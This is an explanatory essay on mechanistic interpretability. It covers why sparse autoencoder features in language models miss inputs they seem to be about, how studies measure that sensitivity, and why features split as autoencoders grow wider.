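# Why an interpretability feature stays silent on inputs that related features respond to

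## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to miss an input?

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that every layer updates in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

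A single entry in the list seldom has a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) observes that individual neurons in large language models rarely match one recognisable property of the text, and that many respond to a mixture of unrelated properties. So researchers look for better units, which they call features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks each activation into a few parts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports SAE features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in computer code in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model.

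When the brain-science feature fires strongly, the text is about brain science. But the feature also outputs zero at every token of some passages that are plainly about brain science, while related features respond. How to interpret these zeros depends on how an SAE produces features and how people name them.

### Concepts as directions

Nearly all of this work assumes that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises the idea. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write an activation a as a weighted sum,

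a = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_M v_M

where each v is the direction of one concept and each z is the strength of that concept in the input. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the strengths for tennis, for each player, for England and for a decisive victory are above zero. Almost all the others are zero, which is what "sparse" means here.

The number of concepts, M, is far larger than the number of dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training small networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five concepts were active most of the time, the network stored only the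 two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, meaning that reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. But if all three concepts are active at equal strength, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can tell this input from one with no active concepts. Reading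 concepts out of superposition therefore means discarding small readings, and sometimes a discarded reading came from a concept that was present.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in an activation a and produces two things, a list of feature values f and a reconstruction â of the original activation:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each feature has its own row of the matrix W_enc, which the SAE multiplies with the activation to get a single number, and its own bias from b_enc, which it adds. The function σ then sets many of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder: each feature has a column of W_dec, its decoder direction, and the SAE adds these columns together in proportion to the feature values. Training adjusts all the numbers to keep a loss small:

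loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where S may be the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty) or the number of features above zero (an L0 penalty), and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to what a person would find natural. An SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. An average of fewer than 300 features were active on a token (this average is called L0), and the SAEs accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

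Many papers call these units "latents". Shi and colleagues prefer that word because it is still unknown whether an SAE's units match anything the model itself uses.

SAEs differ mainly in their activation function, σ. ReLU, the oldest choice, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature and sets any number below that threshold to zero, leaving larger numbers unchanged. TopK, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest numbers on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

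All of them can silence a feature whose direction is present in the activation. Some invented numbers make this concrete:

| Encoder product | Bias | Sum | Activation function | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | ReLU | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | ReLU | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.35 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | TopK with k = 2; two other features at 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 |

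In the second row, the activation points partly along the feature's encoder direction, giving a product of 0.4, but the bias subtracts more than that. In the last row, the evidence for the feature is the same as in the first row, where it fired, and it is silent only because two other features scored higher.

The cut-offs help keep a feature from firing when its concept is absent. Suppose a neighbouring concept has a direction that overlaps with the encoder direction by 0.4. Whenever the neighbour appears at strength 1, the product is 0.4 even if the feature's own concept is absent, and the bias of −0.5 correctly suppresses it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate JumpReLU with this situation, in which the encoder's sum is low but not always negative when the concept is missing. However, a faint but genuine instance of the concept can also give 0.4, and the two cases can't be told apart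 from that number alone.

A feature also has separate encoder and decoder weights. The encoder row determines when the feature fires, the decoder column determines what it contributes, and training does not force the two to match. So a feature's decoder direction can fit its concept perfectly even though its encoder misses some instances of that concept.

### How features get their names

Training produces millions of features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 inputs for each feature they discussed. People wrote the labels "Golden Gate Bridge" and "Brain sciences" after reading such lists.

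Nobody can read the activating examples for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, which gathers activating examples, prompts a model to describe what they have in common, and tests whether a second model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), labels scored significantly better when the examples came from the feature's whole range of activity and not just from the top. Even this wider sample, however, includes only inputs on which the feature fired. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a recent labelling method, includes a filtering step in which a model uses a candidate label and a set of activating examples to judge whether a feature has a single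 meaning.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present given that the feature fires, and sensitivity as the likelihood that the feature fires given that the concept is present. Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall. A list of activating examples gives evidence only about specificity, because it leaves out every text on which the feature didn't fire, including any it missed.

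A good illustration comes from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron responds to the first three. The right label is "pet". Now try "animal". Every picture that activates the neuron does show an animal, so specificity is a perfect 1, and someone who looked only at activating pictures would have no reason to object. But the neuron responds to just three of the six animals, which makes its sensitivity 0.5. The label "dog" errs the other way, with a specificity of two thirds and a sensitivity of 1. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron and not the neuron as a detector of the concept.)

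Specificity is also much easier to measure than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 to 3, and the strong activations matched the labels very well. Measuring sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept and were chosen without using the feature. They could not find an unbiased way to generate such texts at scale, so they did a spot check instead. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This suggests that the feature holds up under translation, but the first sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is a very easy test.

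In a later, harder check, Anthropic had a language model rate snippets of ordinary text for their relevance to each concept, then looked at whether the feature had fired. One snippet discussed why nerve fibres fail to regrow through scar tissue in the central nervous system, and named the proteins that may inhibit regrowth. The model rated it 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience, but the brain-science feature did not fire on any token.

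### Looking past the silent feature

A feature's output of zero says nothing about what else the activation contains. Researchers have three common ways of finding out.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations labelled, for instance, by whether the token starts with S. It learns one direction and one cut-off. If it succeeds on new tokens, the information is in the activation and a weighted sum can extract it. That does not prove the model uses the information, and Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. A probe's failure is even weaker evidence, because a probe could do badly on a concept that the model stores well. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rare concepts stored as opposite directions in a single dimension. Setting negative values to zero in each direction recovers both concepts almost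 perfectly, because they seldom occur together, but the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature. The researcher sets the feature to zero, runs the rest of the network and measures how much the output changes. The size of the change matters because a unit can detect a concept accurately but hardly affect behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion.

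The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Templeton and colleagues ranked features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and found that nearby features consistently had related meanings. The same measure shows how closely a feature's direction aligns with a probe's.

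Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, combined all three on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly. A feature specific to the word "short" fires there instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern absorption.

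### Three readings of a silence

When a feature called X stays silent on a text about X, there are at least three explanations, and they call for different responses.

**The label is too broad.** The feature may respond reliably to something narrower than its label, like the pet neuron labeled "animal". In that case the SAE has made no mistake, and a more precise label fixes the mismatch. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this when they had a language model write new texts to activate a feature. Adding the feature's automated description to the prompt made the texts *less* likely to activate it, which they attributed to some descriptions being too general.

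**The concept is present, but other features represent it**, as in the "short" case. Anthropic saw something similar for brain science, where another feature tended to fire near the word "brain" in contexts that the original feature often missed. Part of the concept may also lie in what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could be up to 35 per cent of the variance for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. In these cases the information is in the model, but monitoring only one feature would miss it.

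One explanation is that the model does not represent the concept at that token. A person judges a whole passage, but an activation belongs to one token at one layer and reflects only the text up to that point. The model may not have computed the topic yet, or may not use it at that token. In either case, the feature is correct to stay silent. This explanation is the hardest to establish, because a failed probe does not show that a concept is absent.

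All three depend on what the feature *should* have done. This has a definite answer in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions and scores each SAE feature for precision and recall against the direction it matches best. Real models come with no such list, though Peng and colleagues argue that one exists. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of concept directions, and the inputs are varied enough, then any smaller set of directions that fits the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many of them on a single input. They also concede grounds for doubt, including that two SAEs differing only in their random starting point learn different features. Until someone settles whether such a list exists, a miss in a real model is relative to a concept that a person had in mind. If a test takes that concept from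 the feature's label, its results cannot distinguish a poor label from a poor feature. Tian and colleagues designed their measurement to avoid using the label.

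## How often do features miss inputs they appear to be about?

Estimates of how often features miss inputs they appear to be about range from roughly 2% to more than 50%. Much of this range comes from differences in where researchers got their test texts and which features they left out of the average. All of the tests count how often features stay silent, without assuming why.

### Searching ordinary text for the concept

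The passage about nerve fibres that the brain-science feature missed comes from a test that Anthropic published in July 2024. The test covered the four features that Templeton and colleagues had showcased: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of existing text, each 128 tokens long, and rated their relevance from 0 to 10. Anthropic used existing text because text written to order may not show a concept in its usual forms and proportions. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed on the ratings, and so did people who spot-checked them.

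A feature counted as detecting its concept if it fired on any of the 128 tokens, however weakly. Even by this lenient standard, the features did not fire on most snippets that contained their concept, including some with very high ratings. The transit feature missed an online discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist-attraction feature missed a passage about Angkor Wat. Claude rated both snippets 9. Anthropic could not score the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the bridge came up too rarely.

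To check whether Templeton and colleagues had picked the wrong features to show, Anthropic counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 each feature in the SAE fired on. The three showcased features ranked between the top 0.1 per cent and the top 10 per cent, so many others fired on more of them. But a feature can fire on many of these snippets without tracking the concept. The top feature for brain science responded to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people, whether or not the study concerned brains. Nobody could work out what the top feature for transit responded to. Only tourist attractions had a convincing alternative, a feature for the history of such places, which fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 but missed some with lower ratings.

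Several features might also divide a topic between them. Anthropic found some support for this when it looked at the 50 features that fired on the most snippets. The snippets fell into groups, each with its own set of active features, as if the model represented different kinds of brain-science text quite differently. But if an SAE captures the model faithfully, some combination of interpretable features should account for every clear instance of a concept. Anthropic could not find such combinations, and it left open the possibility that the SAE misses a good part of what Claude 3 Sonnet has learned about these topics.

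Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and three features are a small sample. The concepts were also broad. For brain science, Claude looked for "discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", and a feature for a narrower concept would miss many of those even if the SAE worked properly.

### Two sentences that differ in one concept

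A month later Anthropic described a test that uses pairs of sentences. Given a concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or the number 7, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that avoids it but is otherwise as similar as possible. The researchers then take a feature that fires on only one of the two sentences. A model reads a set of texts that activate the feature and guesses which sentence also activated it. The guess should be easy if the feature tracks what those texts have in common.

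Anthropic said it often saw a feature fire on one prompt but not another, even though the feature's interpretation fitted both equally well. For instance, a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Anthropic suggested that either the feature does not capture the concept precisely or the researchers' interpretation of the feature is not precise enough.

The test cannot distinguish between these. Its score is the share of correct guesses, which is not a miss rate because the test includes a pair only if the feature fires on one of its sentences. If a flower feature fires on neither sentence, even though one is about a flower, the test excludes the pair and the miss isn't counted. The test is better suited to comparing SAEs. Anthropic used it that way and found that several newer designs beat the original one.

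### When the label is at fault

Other tests start from a feature's label. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write sentences from the label alone, then measures "generative accuracy", the share of those sentences that push the feature above half of its highest activation in the original examples. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a similar measure, clarity, which compares activations on texts written from the label with activations on random texts.

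These are good ways to test a label, but they can be badly misleading about the feature itself when the label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two cases. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it. The feature responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written from the corrected description activated it strongly. A second feature's label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Anyone who trusted the original labels would have concluded that both features missed nearly all the inputs they were supposed to detect.

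*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64. Recall here measures how well the explanations of the features predict when the features fire. The explanations missed many activations, mostly weaker ones, so the figure does not mean that the features themselves missed 36 per cent of the inputs they appear to be about.

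### Testing a feature without naming it

Tian and colleagues cut the label out. Their method has three steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest activations, and the other five are a sample weighted by strength. Each snippet includes ten tokens on either side of the one that activated the feature.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep whatever the snippets share and vary in the ways that they vary.
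3. Run ten new texts through the model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of them on which it fires.

If all 15 snippets mention watermelons, the ten new texts will too, and a feature that fires on seven of them scores 0.7. This score can be computed without deciding whether the feature is "about" watermelons, fruit or groceries.

Before scoring, Tian and colleagues drop any feature for which they can't find 15 activating snippets. They also drop any feature that fails to fire on at least 90 per cent of its own snippets once these are cut to length, because it may need more context than the new texts provide.

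Their most detailed results come from one SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAE has about a million features and an L0 of 107. Of the 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of those scored well. A researcher would most want to use the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 that scored 0.2 or less. Eight scored zero, although Tian and colleagues suspect the test was at fault for three of them, because some of the new texts began with the trigger word and gave the model no context before it.

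A high interpretability score is only weak evidence that a feature rarely misses inputs. Across all 2,061 features, the score's correlation with sensitivity was 0.24. Sensitivity correlated even less with how often a feature fired (−0.06) and with how similar its decoder direction was to that of its closest neighbour (0.06). The last figure is evidence against the simplest explanation of silent features, which is that a near-duplicate fires instead. It doesn't rule out absorption, since the "short" feature that took over from "starts with S" had a direction only slightly aligned with the first-letter probe.

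To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad texts, annotators rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from: 62 generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire, 24 genuine activating texts, and 16 texts written for some other feature. They called 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine texts, and rated only one of the 62 failures unrelated. They rated all 16 texts written for another feature as unrelated or weakly related, so they weren't simply calling every text a match.

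Text copied from the examples would have caused the opposite problem by activating the feature too easily. But the generated texts shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example slightly less often than two real examples did with each other (3.1 versus 3.7 per cent).

I trust the result for the features it covers, with two reservations. One of the researchers helped annotate the texts, although without knowing the source of each text. Also, a person reading twenty tokens may miss something the feature tracks, so a text can look identical and still lack the trigger.

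### What the filters leave out

The filters excluded 51 per cent of the Gemma Scope features tested at a width of 65,000, and 79 per cent at a width of a million. The averages for the widest SAEs therefore describe about a fifth of the features that Tian and colleagues tested.

Across 112 SAEs from the SAEBench benchmark suite, Tian and colleagues also report an average sensitivity of 0.83 without the 90 per cent rule and 0.98 with it. The rule makes sense because a feature that needs a paragraph of context will look insensitive on a short snippet for reasons unrelated to its concept. But the rule also excludes features that are simply fragile. The 0.98 average therefore covers only features already known to fire reliably on short texts. The 0.83 average includes both real misses and misses caused by cutting the texts. Nobody has measured the miss rate of a typical SAE feature, and neither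 average provides it.

The test also excludes any concept that appears fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and concepts that matter for safety may well be that rare. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Wider autoencoders miss more, and so do sparser ones

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at a width of a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. The decline remained when they reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of frequent and infrequent ones, and when they moved the 90 per cent cut-off. It also appeared in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large widths. The filters discard more features as width grows, so if the discarded features are less sensitive than the ones kept, the true decline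 is probably steeper.

At a fixed width, sensitivity rises with L0, so features miss fewer inputs in SAEs that activate more features per token. Tian and colleagues write that "sensitivity increases as sparsity increases", but they use "sparsity" to mean L0, and an SAE with a higher L0 is *less* sparse in the ordinary sense.

In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where every true feature is known, raising L0 from 15 to 45 also increased recall, but it reduced precision. The benchmark combines the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE scored about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent true features. The gap can't be due to wrong labels or to concepts that aren't directions, because the experimenters built every true feature as a direction.

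Whether a feature fires can also depend on what else is in the activation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) combined pairs of true features in a toy model and compared the SAE's response to each pair with its responses to each true feature alone. Few unexpected SAE features fired, but some that had fired for one true feature alone went silent when the second was added. A test that presents concepts one at a time would not detect these misses.

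### A paraphrase test that points the other way

The closest follow-up to Tian's work disagrees with it about L0. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, take a text on which a feature fires, have GPT-4o paraphrase it, and check whether the feature still fires. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, at three widths and three values of k, the number of features that may be active at once. For the features they call rare, the averages were:

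| What changes | Values | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Increasing k, the number of active features, lowered the score, while width hardly mattered. On a larger set of 1,712 pairs, the SAE with the highest width and k scored 0.467, meaning that a rare feature disappeared in more than half of the paraphrases. Huang and colleagues attribute this to crowding at the cut-off, where a small change in wording can let a competing feature take the feature's place. The active feature dropped out 94 per cent of the time in the eighth of cases where it was closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6 per cent in the eighth where it was farthest away.

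Part of the disagreement may come from which features each group counts. Huang and colleagues call a feature "rare" if it is active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations. They leave anything below 0.5 per cent out of their averages, which excludes about three quarters of the features in their largest SAE that ever fire. A feature at 0.5 per cent would fire about 10,000 times in 2 million tokens, whereas Tian and colleagues accept features with 15 examples.

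The bigger difference is that the study averages the activations of all the tokens in a text, up to 64 of them, and tests the features on that single vector. But the SAE learned mainly from individual tokens, and a feature that fires strongly on one token can easily disappear in an average over sixty. So I would not read 0.467 as the miss rate on real tokens. The study also doesn't overturn the earlier finding on L0, because Tian's SAEBench comparison included TopK SAEs and generally showed sensitivity rising with L0, though the results were noisy. Running the paraphrase test token by token would help a lot to settle the question.

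Huang and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with paraphrases, which is that some features track the wording itself. *PSF-Med* (2026) found one in MedGemma 4B, a medical model that answers questions about images. The feature was almost silent on a question about pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, but very active on a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning. Further tests showed that it responded to formal clinical language and went quiet when the phrasing was casual. If a paraphrase makes a formal question casual, this feature will correctly switch off, but the test will record a miss.

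## Why does one feature become several when more features are allowed?

Width was one of the settings that changed how often features missed inputs in the comparison by Tian and colleagues, and it also changes what the features represent. When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, one feature of the narrower SAE often reappears as several features with more specific meanings. Anthropic's interpretability team described this in a one-layer language model in 2023 and named it feature splitting.

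Their main example was base64, a code that turns any computer file into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. The team studied one of the three closely and found that it was silent on some base64 strings because the three features responded to different kinds of token. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired where the string encoded ordinary text, for instance on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Together they seemed to cover what the single feature had covered. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

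At least one of these divisions reflects a distinction the model can use. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never comes right after a single-digit token. Accordingly, the digit feature raised the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter feature did.

Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet too. A San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features became two features at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. But some of the extra features in a wider SAE are new rather than pieces of an old one. The two wider SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features in the narrowest SAE.

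The more common a concept is in the training text, the more likely it is to get its own feature. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50 per cent chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features (those that ever fire). By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion working features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60 per cent of them had a feature in the widest SAE. Combinations of other features may still represent the rest, just as features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

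### Why the penalty favours narrow features

An SAE can lower its L1 penalty by splitting features. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1, and an input contains both at strength 1, so that the activation is u + v. An SAE with one feature for each concept gives both features the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Now add a feature that points along the sum. Its decoder direction must also have length 1, so it is (u + v)/√2. This feature can rebuild the activation alone with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

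Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a penalty about 30 per cent lower. If the directions have a cosine similarity of c, the single feature has a penalty of √(2 + 2c), which is below 2 unless the two directions are identical. An L0 penalty is also lower for the second solution, because it has one active feature instead of two.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The wider SAE is sparser and no less accurate, but it has no feature for blue. Instead, it has features for "blue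 circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". If the shapes are equally common, each of these is silent on two thirds of the blue shapes.

Combined features use up width quickly. Three properties with ten values each take 30 features if each value has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does. Narrow SAEs have no room for the combinations, so they tend to have general features.

A general concept and its special cases put even more pressure on the SAE, because the special case always brings the general one with it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that features must meet if no small change to them would lower the loss. For two features A and B that are sometimes silent together, with decoder directions whose cosine similarity is c, the condition is

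1 − c ≤ (largest value of B where A is silent) / (average value of B over all inputs)

Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador". If both features track their concepts perfectly, "labrador" never fires where "dog" is silent, so the right-hand side is zero. Then c has to be 1, which means that the two directions are the same. So an SAE at its optimum can't have both a perfect "dog" feature and a separate, perfect "labrador" feature. It can satisfy the condition by having one feature per breed and no general one, since features that never fire together pass easily. (Absorption, in which the general feature stays but goes silent on labradors, is another way out.)

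Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among its roughly 3,700 most active features violated the condition. This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. A single token on which B fires without A can be enough for a pair to pass, so features that nest almost perfectly could still be common.

### Finding the pieces of a known concept

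Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probes, linear probes that use only k of the SAE's features. They first train a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They keep the k features with the largest weights, train an ordinary probe on just those, and compute its F1 score. They repeat this with k rising from 1 to 15. The score jumps when the probe gets a second feature if the two have divided the concept between them, but changes little if the first already tracks the concept.

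They count any rise in the score of more than 0.03 as a split. They chose that threshold after looking at clear cases, where the score rose by 0.05 to 0.1. One was the letter L, in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105. One feature fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", and the score rose sharply between k = 1 and k = 2. The score hardly changed for the letter N. Sparser Gemma Scope SAEs split the letters more often, as expected from the arithmetic above.

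The method needs labelled examples, so it can find only the pieces of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A jump in the F1 score is also slightly ambiguous, because a second feature can raise the score by covering inputs that the first one misses or, if the probe gives it a negative weight, by marking the first one's false alarms. Reading the texts that activate each feature, as Chanin and colleagues did for L, shows which of these happened.

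### Separating refinements from new features

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths without choosing concepts in advance, using a method they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its features, so they could add the contribution of a feature from a wide SAE to a narrow SAE's reconstruction and measure how the error changed. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If it rises, the narrow SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

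They did this with eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope. Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so for each feature of the wider SAE they found the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. In GPT-2, features whose best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they classed these as new and the rest as refinements of existing features. For Gemma Scope the threshold was 0.4. They chose both thresholds after looking at the data, so the share of "new" features in any SAE depends partly on that choice.

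Of the 1,536 features in the wider SAE, 657 had no close match in the narrower one, which had 768. Adding all 657 to the narrow SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where that feature was active, the narrow SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The narrow SAE therefore reconstructed those inputs noticeably worse, rather than just representing "make sure" with a broader feature.

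Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of this. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94 per cent of features had a close match, against 57 per cent here.

The other 879 features overlap with old ones, so adding them would duplicate information. Leask and colleagues instead grouped similar features across the two SAEs and replaced each group's features from the narrow SAE with those from the wide one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, which fits the idea that refinements exist to reduce the sparsity penalty. The effect on the error is less clear, because they report an average improvement in the main text but write in the appendix that swaps generally increased the error.

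In some groups, a feature in the wider SAE was also similar to two or more features in the narrower one, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". So a specific feature does not always come from a single broader one.

### Taking a feature apart

If wide SAEs combine simpler features, it should be possible to separate those features again. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, used about four of them to reconstruct each direction, and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

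A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system decomposed into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini their descriptions and asked which of five features they came from. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. However, the four wrong options were random features, so a rough sense of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

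A comparison with narrower SAEs is better evidence. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 features, and replacing each part with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE of similar width made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So a wide SAE can still contain the directions for "scientist" and "German" inside the decoder direction of "Einstein". Someone who checks only whether a "scientist" feature fired would miss them.

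This doesn't show that the parts are the true units. The meta-SAE leaves 45 per cent of the variance unexplained, and since it is an SAE, its own sparsity constraint may lead it to learn combinations too. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found a correct width. They tested how well the single best feature of each GPT-2 SAE could classify texts in eight datasets, and the best width varied by dataset. They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

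### Does splitting ever stop?

In 2023, Anthropic's team conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE with unlimited width would find. On that view, a narrow SAE summarizes the ideal set, and splitting ends once the SAE is wide enough to represent every feature in it.

Dorrell argues that splitting would go well beyond any such set. The argument extends the comparison between 2 and √2. If an activation uses two features with different directions, a single feature pointing straight at the activation would rebuild it just as well with a smaller penalty. If width isn't penalized, the SAE can always add that feature, so at the optimum no activation uses more than one. Two activations can then share a feature only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the decoder's bias b, so the SAE has one feature per ray of data.

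The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the feature values, so the penalty is L1.
- Feature values can't be negative, and decoder directions have length 1.
- There is no encoder. Each input gets whatever feature values minimise the loss.
- Training reaches the best possible solution, and the width is practically unlimited.

Under these assumptions, an activation at distance r from b gets a single feature with value r − λ, or no feature if r is less than λ. So even an SAE with unlimited width would have no active features on some inputs.

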